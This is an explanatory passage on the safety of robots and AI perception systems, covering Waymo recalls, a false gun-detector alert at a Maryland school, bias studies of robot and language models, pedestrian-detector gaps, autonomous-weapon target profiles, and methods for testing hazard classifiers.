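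Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but two analyses that found such large differences are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often.

The crash record doesn't resolve the concerns behind the recalls, though. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so a dangerous habit can go a long time without adding to the crash count. Crash totals also leave out much of what happened on freeways, because Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets, according to its safety page.

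It would be more useful to compare how often Waymo cars and human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at the human rate before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the filing doesn't give the figure. In its public statement about the buses, the company instead cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

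Software errors can also spread across a whole fleet, whereas a bad driver's habits are usually their own. One Waymo update gave thousands of cars the same mistaken reaction to school buses within weeks. The company could also send all of them a correction in under two weeks, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people.

### When stopping is dangerous

The threshold formula assumes that the robot has only one response and that it works. A car approaching water can respond in at least three ways, and stopping on a fast road is itself risky. The invented costs below show how the best choice changes with the chance that the water is deep.

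| Response | Cost if the water is shallow | Cost if it is deep | Cheapest when the chance of deep water is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on at full speed | 0 | 1,000 | Below 1% |
| Slow down and drive through | 2 | 800 | 1% to 6% |
| Stop | 50 | 50 | Above 6% |

If a lorry is close behind and the penalty for stopping is 200 instead of 50, slowing down remains the choice with the lowest expected penalty until the chance of deep water reaches about 25%. Software that follows this rule will sometimes detect a flood and drive into it, even if it calculates correctly. Waymo's filing doesn't explain how its software chose to slow down, so the car in April may have used a much simpler rule.

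Designers can also plan for the robot's failures. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) assume that household robots will sometimes drop things or lose power whatever their makers do, and try to limit the damage. For example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water down a hallway could hold it on the side away from a person. Keeping far away from everything would also be safe, but would leave the robot little room to work.

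Their method gives each possible path a total cost:

movement cost + w × the sum of (probability of harm × severity)

The probability is the chance that a failure at a given moment would harm a particular person or object. The severity depends on what the robot is carrying and what it would hit, and w sets how much harm matters compared with efficient movement.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula with a simulated arm that carried an object across a table. They gave some items on the table a severity of 10 and others 2, and set w to 1. The software estimated the probability of harm from how much the carried object overlapped each item when viewed from above. The researchers then ran each of four paths 60 times, with a 25% chance each time that the arm would drop the object.

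| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Average harm in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

Path 2 had the lowest total, so the formula would choose it, but it did the most harm in the simulation. Path 3 had almost the same total and did one fourteenth of the harm. The predictions were right about which path was safest and which was most harmful, but for paths 1 and 2 they were too low by a factor of about ten or more. If the formula had used the simulated harm instead, path 3 would have had the lowest total. Weighing severity is sensible, but it needs calibrated probabilities as much as a simple threshold does.

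The test was small, with about 15 expected drops per path, and the researchers supplied the severities. The researchers suggest that a vision-language model could estimate severity from a robot's camera images. The robot would then rely on the model to judge that a laptop matters more than a cushion, but someone would still have to choose w.

An emergency stop can itself cause the kind of failure that Nguyen and colleagues studied. In their simulator, a complete shutdown cuts all control of the affected joints, as some emergency stops do, and the arm falls under its own weight. An arm that keeps its motors on and holds still won't fall, but it may leave a pan on a hot burner, as one of the filters did in the wax experiment. If an alarm goes off while a robot is carrying a knife past a toddler, dropping the knife and freezing with it at the child's height are both poor responses. Raising the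 knife slowly out of reach would be better, but only if the engineers have given the robot that option and tested that it works.

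## Deciding that a person is a threat

A danger classifier is easiest to tune when engineers can check afterwards whether the danger was real. If a robot stops because it classified a stove as hot, they can measure the stove's temperature. An infrared camera supplied the labels in the wax experiment in much the same way. A classifier that decides whether a person is a threat is harder to tune, because no instrument can measure whether someone intends to hurt somebody.

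A camera can record that a man is running or holding something long and dark, but whether he is a threat depends on his intentions and sometimes on his legal status. A police officer may carry a pistol into a school, for example, but a pupil may not. Someone therefore has to write a rule for judging from appearance who is a threat, and the labels on training examples reflect that rule. If annotators disagree about whether a man loitering by a gate is a threat, they can't settle it by measurement, as they could for a hot burner, and can only ask whoever wrote their guidelines.

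Later events don't reliably show whether the label was right, either. If guards stop the man and he goes home, he may have been harmless, or the guards may have deterred him. If a security company trained a classifier on its old incident reports, the classifier would learn whom the guards used to stop. If they seldom questioned people in suits, few of those people would appear in the reports as suspicious.

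Many products avoid part of this problem by detecting weapons instead of trying to judge intent. A gun is a physical object, so a search can establish whether it is there. The institution then adds its own rule about what counts as a threat. A school can treat any gun on its grounds as a threat, but that rule would be useless at a shooting range.

The best-documented systems of this kind are fixed cameras and walk-through scanners. Patrol robots and drones raise the same problem because their cameras also record only appearances. A robot could move closer for a second look, which would correct some mistakes, but it could also follow someone or block their way before anybody had checked the alarm.

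### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, several police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground, he told The Banner, a local news outlet. They handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag.

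The school district's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, had flagged the bag as a possible firearm. The district has run the software since 2023 on footage from more than 7,000 cameras, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Omnilert attributed the mistake to the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it.

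A person caught the error almost at once. Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, a computer-generated summary that cites district records, gives a timeline. It is second-hand, so the exact minutes deserve some caution:

- At 7:04 p.m. the software flagged a possible gun.
- By 7:06 safety staff had cancelled the alert.
- At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert, unaware that anyone had cancelled it.
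- At about 7:23 the police arrived.

The principal told the school's resource officer, who called the county police, according to AFRO. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators. The principal had received the alarm but not the correction, and so acted on a report of a gun that the security department already knew was wrong.

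Omnilert and the school district said that the technology had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the software's job is to pass anything resembling a gun to a human reviewer. False alarms are then normal, and the software's responsibility ends when the reviewer opens the alert. But what happened to Allen came after that point. Anyone judging the whole system, from the camera to the police car, would have to call it a failure, even though the reviewer made the right decision within two minutes.

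Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that when something goes badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". *Commitment to School Safety* (2025), a joint statement by Baltimore County Public Schools, Jones and the police, promised further steps to make sure staff understand the procedures. According to Particle News, these include yearly retraining and clearer instructions for alerts after school hours.

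Retraining may keep a cancelled alarm from going further, but it won't reduce the number of alarms. In November the same software set off another large response in the district, at Parkville High School, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025), which relies on a local television report. To judge whether two such incidents are a lot, parents would need to know how many alerts staff quietly cancel and how many guns the software has found.

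Human review would protect people from a patrol robot with the same detector only if the robot waited those two minutes before acting. A manufacturer that advertised a faster response would be offering to skip the review, which was the one step that worked at Kenwood.

### Turning up the sensitivity

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI security scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. A proposed settlement would ban Evolv from making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts, which usually last several years. Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*.

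One incident in the complaint shows how a school can end up redefining a weapon by adjusting a scanner. In 2022 a seven-inch knife passed through an Evolv scanner at a school, and someone later used it in a stabbing. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that school officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which produced a 50% false-positive rate. Taken literally, that means half of the people without a weapon set off the alarm. The school could either let some large knives through or stop half of the pupils who had no weapon. A customer who had read only that the scanner distinguishes weapons from harmless objects would not have expected this trade-off.

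New York City tried Evolv's scanners in 20 subway stations from July to October 2024. In 2,749 scans, there were 118 false alarms, and searches found 12 knives and no guns, according to the digital-rights group EFF. If every knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct. EFF sees these figures as a sign that the technology doesn't work. The figures are poor, but they don't show how many weapons the scanners missed or whether seeing a scanner led anyone to leave a gun at home. The 9% also includes every knife as a correct alarm, though some may have belonged to people who use them for work, such as cooks.

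Even a perfect scanner checks only the people who walk through it. In an article on US states promoting AI weapons detection, Education Week (2026) describes two shootings at one school in Dallas. In April 2024, a student walked through the metal detectors at the entrance and later shot a classmate in the thigh. The school police blamed human error. A year later, a classmate opened a locked side door for a different student, who wounded four people with a gun. An expert in the article said that schools, unlike airports, have no sealed area that staff screen from opening time until everyone has left.

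### Asking a robot to find the criminal

Weapon detectors at least look for an object, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also be asked to pick out a kind of person.

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested how a simulated robot arm responded to commands that described people. The arm's control software used CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pictures on the internet to match images with captions. In each trial, the arm faced two blocks, each covered with a passport-style photo of a different person, and received one of 62 commands. These included "pack the doctor block in the brown box" and others that asked for a criminal or a murderer. The people in the photos had stated their own race and sex. The researchers ran 1.3 million trials, and the arm could make up to three moves in each.

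Across all commands, the arm packed men's faces in about 50% of trials and women's in about 40%. It also packed white faces more often than Asian, Latino or Black ones. When told to pack a "criminal block", however, the arm chose Black men about 10% more often than when told to pack a "person block", after adjusting for how often it chose white men under each command. It chose Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor" and chose women of every group less often for "doctor".

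The test is artificial, since robots don't normally meet people as photographs on cubes, and CLIP is now an old model. With so many trials, even small differences are statistically significant. But the more important result doesn't depend on the size of those differences. Nothing in a photo shows whether a person is a criminal, so the robot should have left both blocks alone every time. Hundt and colleagues observe that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have done this in every trial, but the robot they tested did it in only 33%.

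If engineers removed every difference between the groups, the arm would still wrongly identify innocent people as threats, at the same rate for all races and both sexes. Tests for bias are a good way to find out whom a threat classifier harms, but a classifier can pass them without being able to detect threats.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked similar questions of two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). This is the research behind the King's College London announcement that every model tested was prone to discrimination. One task was to complete a sentence in which a security patrol officer rates a person as low, medium or high risk. The prompt gave one fact about the person, such as a nationality, religion or disability, but not what the person was doing. The researchers recorded the probability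 that the model assigned to each rating.

GPT-3.5 gave a "high" risk rating a probability near zero for almost everyone, but about 50% for an Iraqi person. Mistral 7B gave that rating a probability of about 40% on average, but 50% or more for people described as Black, Arab, Romani, Nigerian, Pakistani, Jewish or deaf, among others, and at least 70% for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. Japanese, British and European people were rated the least risky.

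The wording used to describe a person's identity also affected the results. In another task, GPT-3.5 confidently predicted that a "gypsy" person's office would be dirty, but not a "Romani" person's, although the two words refer to the same people. A patrol robot using such a model could assess the same person differently depending on which word its operators used.

Both models are several generations old, and the set-up forced them to choose one of three ratings. A newer model might refuse, as OpenAI's later GPT-4o did when other researchers asked it to guess people's ethnicity and gender from street images. A fair criticism of the security task is that no sensible patrol robot would include religion or nationality in its prompt, but personal details can get into a prompt without anyone asking for them. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*,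 Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model describe 3,346 traffic scenes. The model mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although the instructions didn't request it.

### Who gets a car to stop

Yoldas and colleagues wanted those descriptions to test whether a model's driving decisions depend on who is crossing. This kind of bias exists among human drivers. In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for a driver to let them cross.

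The researchers removed mentions of gender and kept 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then made many copies of each scene that differed only in one or two added details, such as the pedestrian's age, religion or disability. Four language models had to decide whether the car should stop.

Three of the models stopped nearly every time for most groups. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text did not indicate a gender, 61% when it described a woman, and 10% when it described the pedestrian as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed people and at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category. Most of the differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant, and some of the significant ones were only half a percentage point.

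A paralysed person is, if anything, less able to get out of the way, so Qwen-3's answers make no sense as a judgement of danger. They may result from a contradiction in the description, which has a paralysed person about to walk across a road. That might explain this result, but not the gap between women and pedestrians of unstated gender.

For models that take images, the researchers couldn't produce two photos that differed only in the pedestrian, so they had each model predict the pedestrian's characteristics and compared its decisions across those predictions. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop the car for 7% of the people it classified as having fair skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin, but SPHINX chose to stop for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the surroundings may influence this version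 of the test. A model might predict different characteristics for people on busy streets and also stop less often there.

If each model has its own bias, a carmaker can't apply one standard correction and has to test the model it uses, then retest it after every update. The researchers couldn't run the image test on GPT-4o because it refused to guess personal characteristics, which the test required. Race may still affect a model's decisions even if a safeguard stops the model from discussing it.

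Deleting personal details from the text before the model decides seems the most practical remedy. On average, the models told the car to stop more often without these details. But Mistral did so less often when the text gave no gender, and a model that works from the camera image has no text to edit.

### People whom detectors overlook

A self-driving car has to detect people before it can decide whether to stop for them. If it fails to notice a teenager walking home at night, it may hit him, whereas a patrol robot's threat classifier can harm him by wrongly singling him out.

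Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. Annotators labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and gender, and one of the four image collections already had labels for skin tone. The first version of the paper reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 percentage points. In a revised version, under the title *Bias Behind the Wheel*, that gap disappeared. These are the revised averages for the share of people the detectors missed:

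| Pedestrians | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned | 27.2% | 44.0% |

With day and night results combined, the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, but the difference of 0.44 points was not statistically significant. People who quote the original title are therefore citing a finding that its authors no longer report.

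Newer work also finds little difference. YOLO11, a more recent general-purpose detector, found about 82% to 83% of people across demographic groups in two collections of photographs, and did slightly better on darker skin, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). But those photographs don't test detection while driving at night. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which detectors were 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence on skin tone is mixed, and any gap probably depends on the detector and the lighting.

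The evidence on children is much stronger. All eight detectors in the revised study missed children significantly more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues think size may be the reason, since a small body fills fewer pixels. Better detectors didn't close the gap. Faster R-CNN missed only 5% of adults but 26% of children, a wider gap than for CSP, which missed 38% of adults and 50% of children. The images contained 19,524 labelled adults and 591 children, so a company that reported only the overall miss rate would in effect be reporting the rate for adults.

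Posture also affects whether a detector misses a person. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people standing with their legs together, people with straight arms, and people seen from the side, as most people crossing in front of the car are. The detector with the lowest miss rate, Cascade R-CNN, was also the fairest, with the smallest gaps between postures.

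A carmaker can measure and reduce all these errors because people agree on which pictures show a child. If a detector overlooks children, collecting more images of them is a sensible fix. That approach wouldn't work for a classifier of criminals, because nobody could say which faces to collect.

### Target profiles

A weapon that picks its own targets also needs a description of what to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, calls this description a "target profile". ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or weight. The weapon strikes when these measurements fit the profile, which might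 be the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle.

The definition doesn't require AI. A landmine fits it, though its profile is little more than pressure on a plate, which a child can match as well as a soldier. A more complex weapon can have a more detailed profile, but in both cases the user has approved a description and not a particular target. The ICRC points out that the user can't know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

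*Target profiles* (2020), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, proposed defining and regulating these weapons by their target profiles, the patterns that trigger them. This is more practical than arguing about how "intelligent" a weapon is, because every such weapon must contain a triggering pattern and regulators can ask what it represents. In Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, a speaker describes the profile as the representation through which a user relates to the system.

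According to the ICRC, armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present and with a human supervisor who can intervene. Lawyers call these objects military objectives "by nature". Other objects become military objectives only through their use, and lose that status when the use ends. The status of a person can change faster still:

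| Person or object | What sensors can record | What decides whether an attack may be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Warship | Shape, size and radar signature | It is a military objective by nature |
| Bus that carried soldiers this morning | A bus | Whether the army is still using it |
| Soldier who is surrendering | A uniform, a posture, perhaps a rifle | Whether the soldier is giving up |
| Wounded soldier | A uniform and a body on the ground | Whether the wound has put the soldier out of action |
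| Farmer with a rifle | An armed person | Whether the farmer is taking part in the fighting |

A classifier could identify "uniform" and "rifle" with perfect accuracy and still get the last three rows wrong. The wounded soldier looks much like one lying down to aim, and the farmer may carry the rifle to guard sheep. Adding "raised hands" to the list of classes would not be enough, because an injured soldier may be unable to raise them and a fighter may raise them as a trick. Surrender is also a form of communication, and it works only if someone on the other side can accept it. The law forbids armed forces to deny quarter, which means refusing to let enemies surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper*, submitted to UN talks in August 2026, lists this rule among those that such weapons risk breaking.

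### Would a machine judge better than a soldier?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for machine recognition in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers kill civilians partly because they are afraid, angry, exhausted or looking for revenge. None of these affects a machine. It doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has better information, even if it is destroyed as a result. It can also combine data from several sensors quickly and apply the same rule every time. Arkin expects it to be imperfect but to make fewer unlawful attacks than people do.

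This is a serious argument, because the human record is bad and banning a more accurate weapon could lead to more civilian deaths. But calmness helps only if the machine has the information it needs. A frightened soldier may shoot a farmer whom a calm one would have recognised, and a machine that has only the category "armed person" will make the same mistake without fear. Consistency is also a risk, because every copy of a weapon would share a faulty profile, as Waymo's cars shared a mistaken reaction to school buses.

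Testing whether machines would make fewer errors than people requires data that are hard to get. Engineers would need many recordings of people surrendering in different places, seen from the angles and distances at which the weapon would operate. Real examples are rare, and staged ones may not resemble them. Someone would also have to decide which of the recorded people had been fighters, often relying on reports by the force that attacked them. A weapon trained on those decisions could reproduce that force's mistakes.

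The ICRC's legal objection is that the rules on attack require people to assess each situation and remain accountable for that assessment, which they can't hand over to a machine. Before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. A commander could plausibly do this for a weapon that intercepts missiles over open sea for a few minutes, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for one that looks for armed people in a town all afternoon. If the software also keeps learning after activation, the target profile may change after the commander has approved it.

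Some opponents would object even to a weapon that made no errors. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the "dehumanisation" in its title means reducing a person to a pattern of sensor data. This objection won't convince someone who thinks that only the number of civilian deaths matters, and much of the disagreement over these weapons comes from that difference.

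Arkin's case is strongest for software that can only stop an attack. If a person has chosen a target and a classifier detects what may be a child nearby, the software could cancel the attack. A false alarm would mean a missed opportunity. If the classifier failed to detect a child, the attack would go ahead as it would have without the software, provided that nobody had become less careful by relying on it. Using the same classifier to start attacks would require far stronger evidence that it is reliable.

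### What governments have put in writing

A group of government experts has been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Its draft report on the 2024 to 2026 sessions appeared in July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects a user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for human judgement and control, testing in realistic and varied conditions, and functions that identify targets predictably and reliably.

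The draft does not ban weapons that target people. It also drops a restriction in a December 2025 version that would have limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but wants both provisions in the final version. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people.

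A rule of that kind would be easier to apply than a required level of accuracy, because an inspector could ask what the profile represents without determining how often the weapon is right. It would be harder to enforce for weapons with replaceable software, since an army could quickly change a profile for vehicles to one for people. The ICRC also worries that such weapons would spread to police forces. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a match with a stored profile can't establish that either condition is met.

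The ICRC urged governments to adopt the draft and pass it to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, as the basis for negotiations in 2027.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and it doesn't rule out target profiles that represent people. The "appropriate" level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation, which gives the department flexibility and makes a breach hard to prove.

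At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. That commitment doesn't cover other weapons, and extending the words "human control" to them would leave mostly unsettled what a person must decide. A person who examines each target and decides whether to attack has control, but an army could claim that someone who approved a target profile the day before has control too.

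## Testing for dangers the definition left out

A team normally tests a danger classifier on examples labelled by the same rule as its training data. Any danger the rule leaves out, such as one not covered by SafeCasa's labels for drops and collisions, is then missing from the test too, so even a perfect score shows only that the classifier has learned the rule.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a checking procedure for robot arms, passes a control model only if the model meets five limits, including at least 92% successful grasps, no collisions and no more than 3% of objects dropped. The limits are sensible, but none depends on what the arm is carrying or who receives it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives examples of simulated runs that counted as successes even though the arm briefly pressed too hard or displaced something it should have left alone.

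A test can even reward something that has nothing to do with danger. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined six sets of scenes labelled safe or unsafe. In one set, MSSBench chat, unsafe pictures tended to be larger files. A rule that called a picture unsafe if its longer side was over 640 pixels got 82.3% of the labels right without looking at the scene. It tied two of seven commercial AI models and beat four, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. When the researchers selected cases where size did not predict the label, the rule's accuracy fell to chance and Opus scored 92%.

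### Pairs of scenes

A robot may also avoid doing harm only because it is clumsy, as MolmoAct2 did in RoboHarm. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates clumsiness from caution with pairs of simulated scenes. Both scenes in a pair need the same kind of movement in the same setting, but only one is dangerous. For example, the task is to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a cooktop in the other. Leaving the power bank off the cooktop shows some judgement only if the robot can put it on the tray.

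The collection has 51 dangerous tasks in seven categories, from fire and electricity to privacy and lost property. For their main experiments, the researchers used ten pairs of tasks, each with a safe and a dangerous version, and trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions only. The models got better at the dangerous versions too. Early in training, the model π0 never put a harmful item such as medication into a drink. By the end it did so in 34% of runs, compared with 33% for the harmless version. Across all ten pairs, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

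The same thing happened on a real robot arm, with a soft dummy in place of the baby and the power strip unplugged. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, and it made the dangerous handover to the dummy in 82 of 100 trials.

Chen and colleagues call this increase "hazard amplification", but some increase is unsurprising, because a model can't drop a battery into a glass until it has learned to pick one up with its gripper. The more worrying result is that the finished model treated the two versions almost alike.

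Counting only completed harm can also rank models wrongly. The researchers recorded whether each arm reached a critical point, just before the harm became hard to reverse. In the dangerous version of a task involving an electrical socket, the model NORA completed 34% of runs and VLA-Adapter 36%, but NORA reached the critical point in 62% of runs and VLA-Adapter in only 46%. NORA was the more dangerous model, although it failed more often after reaching that point.

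The team then tried two remedies. One was a separate vision-language model that checked the instruction and the camera image and froze the arm if it predicted harm. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, and it also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. When the robot was about to throw valuables in the bin, the checker rated the risk at 0.1 and let it continue. The checker was prompted to judge whether the next step "could cause harm", and it apparently didn't classify losing a ring as harm. The test exposed this gap only because Chen and colleagues had a broader definition of danger than the one they gave the checker.

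The other remedy was to add demonstrations in which the arm approaches a dangerous task and then withdraws. In simulation, the rate at which π0 completed hazardous tasks fell from 33% to 4%, with no loss on the safe tasks. On the real arm it fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. These results are impressive for dangers that somebody has listed, but the software generated the refusals from the same kind of scenarios that the researchers used for testing. The results are therefore little evidence of how π0 would handle a danger that nobody thought to include.

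The instructions in these pairs also differ, so a model could respond to the words alone. The checker still caught 92% of hazards when the researchers gave it only the text, compared with 24% when they gave it only the image. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs with smaller differences. In one, a photo of a railing at a cliff edge is paired with a question about whether it is all right to stand either "behind" the railing or "beyond" it. In others, the question stays the same and the two pictures differ only in one small region.

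Someone still chooses what to vary in each pair, however closely the images match. *SafetyPairs* (2025) offers more than 1,500 pairs of images, each edited to cross the line drawn by a written safety policy. The pairs test whether a model follows that policy, and they don't cover dangers the policy leaves out.

*Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) avoided some of this by starting from dashcam recordings of real accidents. Editing software erased the road user involved in the accident from 207 clips and, in a control version, only changed that road user's colour. Half a second before impact, GPT-6 Astra's warning rate was 62 percentage points lower with the road user erased, so it had mostly been reacting to that road user. Claude Opus 5.5 still warned in 25 of 81 clips where the erasure had worked, while a person who watched the same clips warned in six.

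Annotators had marked the moment when each hazard began, and tests often use such marks to decide whether a warning came in time. The study also found that in 35 of 120 accident clips, at least two of Vasileva's three human raters wanted to warn before that moment. Some of those early warnings may have been luck, since a majority also warned early in 10% of clips without a hazard. But a test that treats the marked moment as correct would penalise a model for noticing some dangers as early as people do.

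### Records that don't depend on the labels

Injuries, damage, near misses and complaints can reveal dangers that designers didn't list. They are the most direct check on a definition, but reports of them arrive late, and many incidents are never reported.

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US regulator NHTSA, records that the agency opened an inquiry into Waymo on October 17, 2025 because of a media report about one of its cars in Atlanta on September 22. The agency had received no complaints and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

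Austin had better records because at least some of its school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, as the NTSB notes. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 incidents the school district documented came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about software updates. The district counted incidents under Texas traffic law, not Waymo's definition of correct behaviour near a bus.

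Crashes are harder to overlook than near misses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with a crash report filed under a standing federal order. None of the early school-bus incidents involved a crash, so no such report would have drawn attention to them.

Even crash reports can be late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's reporting order sets deadlines of one or five days from when the company learns of a crash. Early information suggested that communication faults in the vehicles had contributed to some of the delays. The letter opened an audit and made no finding, but it suggests that a manufacturer's crash count also depends on whether its cars can send messages.

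Households are likely to report even less. If a robot scorches a soft toy and nobody is hurt, the family will probably throw the toy away, and the manufacturer may never learn that its list of dangers is incomplete.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose a team puts a robot in front of a dangerous situation n times and it responds correctly every time. The true miss rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n correct responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a clean run became less than 5% likely, so they solve

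(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, works this out as 13.9% for 20 trials and 5.8% for 50. The table extends the calculation to a fleet of kitchen robots that together meet a hot burner 10,000 times a day.

| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Misses a day in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Up to about 1,390 |
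| 100 | 3.0% | Up to about 295 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to about 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to about one in 100 days |

After refusal training, Chen and colleagues' real robot arm completed the dangerous handover to the dummy in 0 of 100 trials, down from 82. A true rate of almost 3% could still produce that result.

A less demanding standard needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a robot fails less than 5% of the time. If one run fails, the number rises to 77. The required number grows faster as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, so a robot that barely meets the standard needs the most trials.

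Only encounters with the danger count towards the sample size, n. If a toddler is within reach of a hot pan in one of every 1,000 kitchen scenes, a robot needs about three million kitchen scenes to encounter that danger 3,000 times. Teams therefore stage the danger, but they can only stage dangers they have already thought of.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a set-up or an operator, or run continuously from one to the next. A team might run 3,000 trials, 100 in each of 30 kitchens. If the robot always recognises the burner in a given kitchen or always misses it, repeating the trial there adds no information. The team then has only 30 independent trials, and the highest plausible miss rate is 9.5%, not 0.1%.

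Someone has to recognise a miss to count it, so a test run with no recorded misses is no evidence about dangers that the scoring rule leaves out.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

No test can include every danger, so some engineers have the robot watch for situations that its training didn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds this check to the latent safety filter, which uses a learned world model to predict where each action leads. Those predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot.

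The researchers trained several extra networks to predict what happens next. These tend to agree where the training data are plentiful and disagree where they are thin, and the size of the disagreement gives an uncertainty score, u. If all the networks predict that an outcome is random, they still agree, so ordinary randomness adds little to u. The filter then replaces its usual measure of distance from failure, h, with

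min{h, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. The result is negative if the robot has reached a known failure or if u is greater than ε, so the filter steers away from both in the same way.

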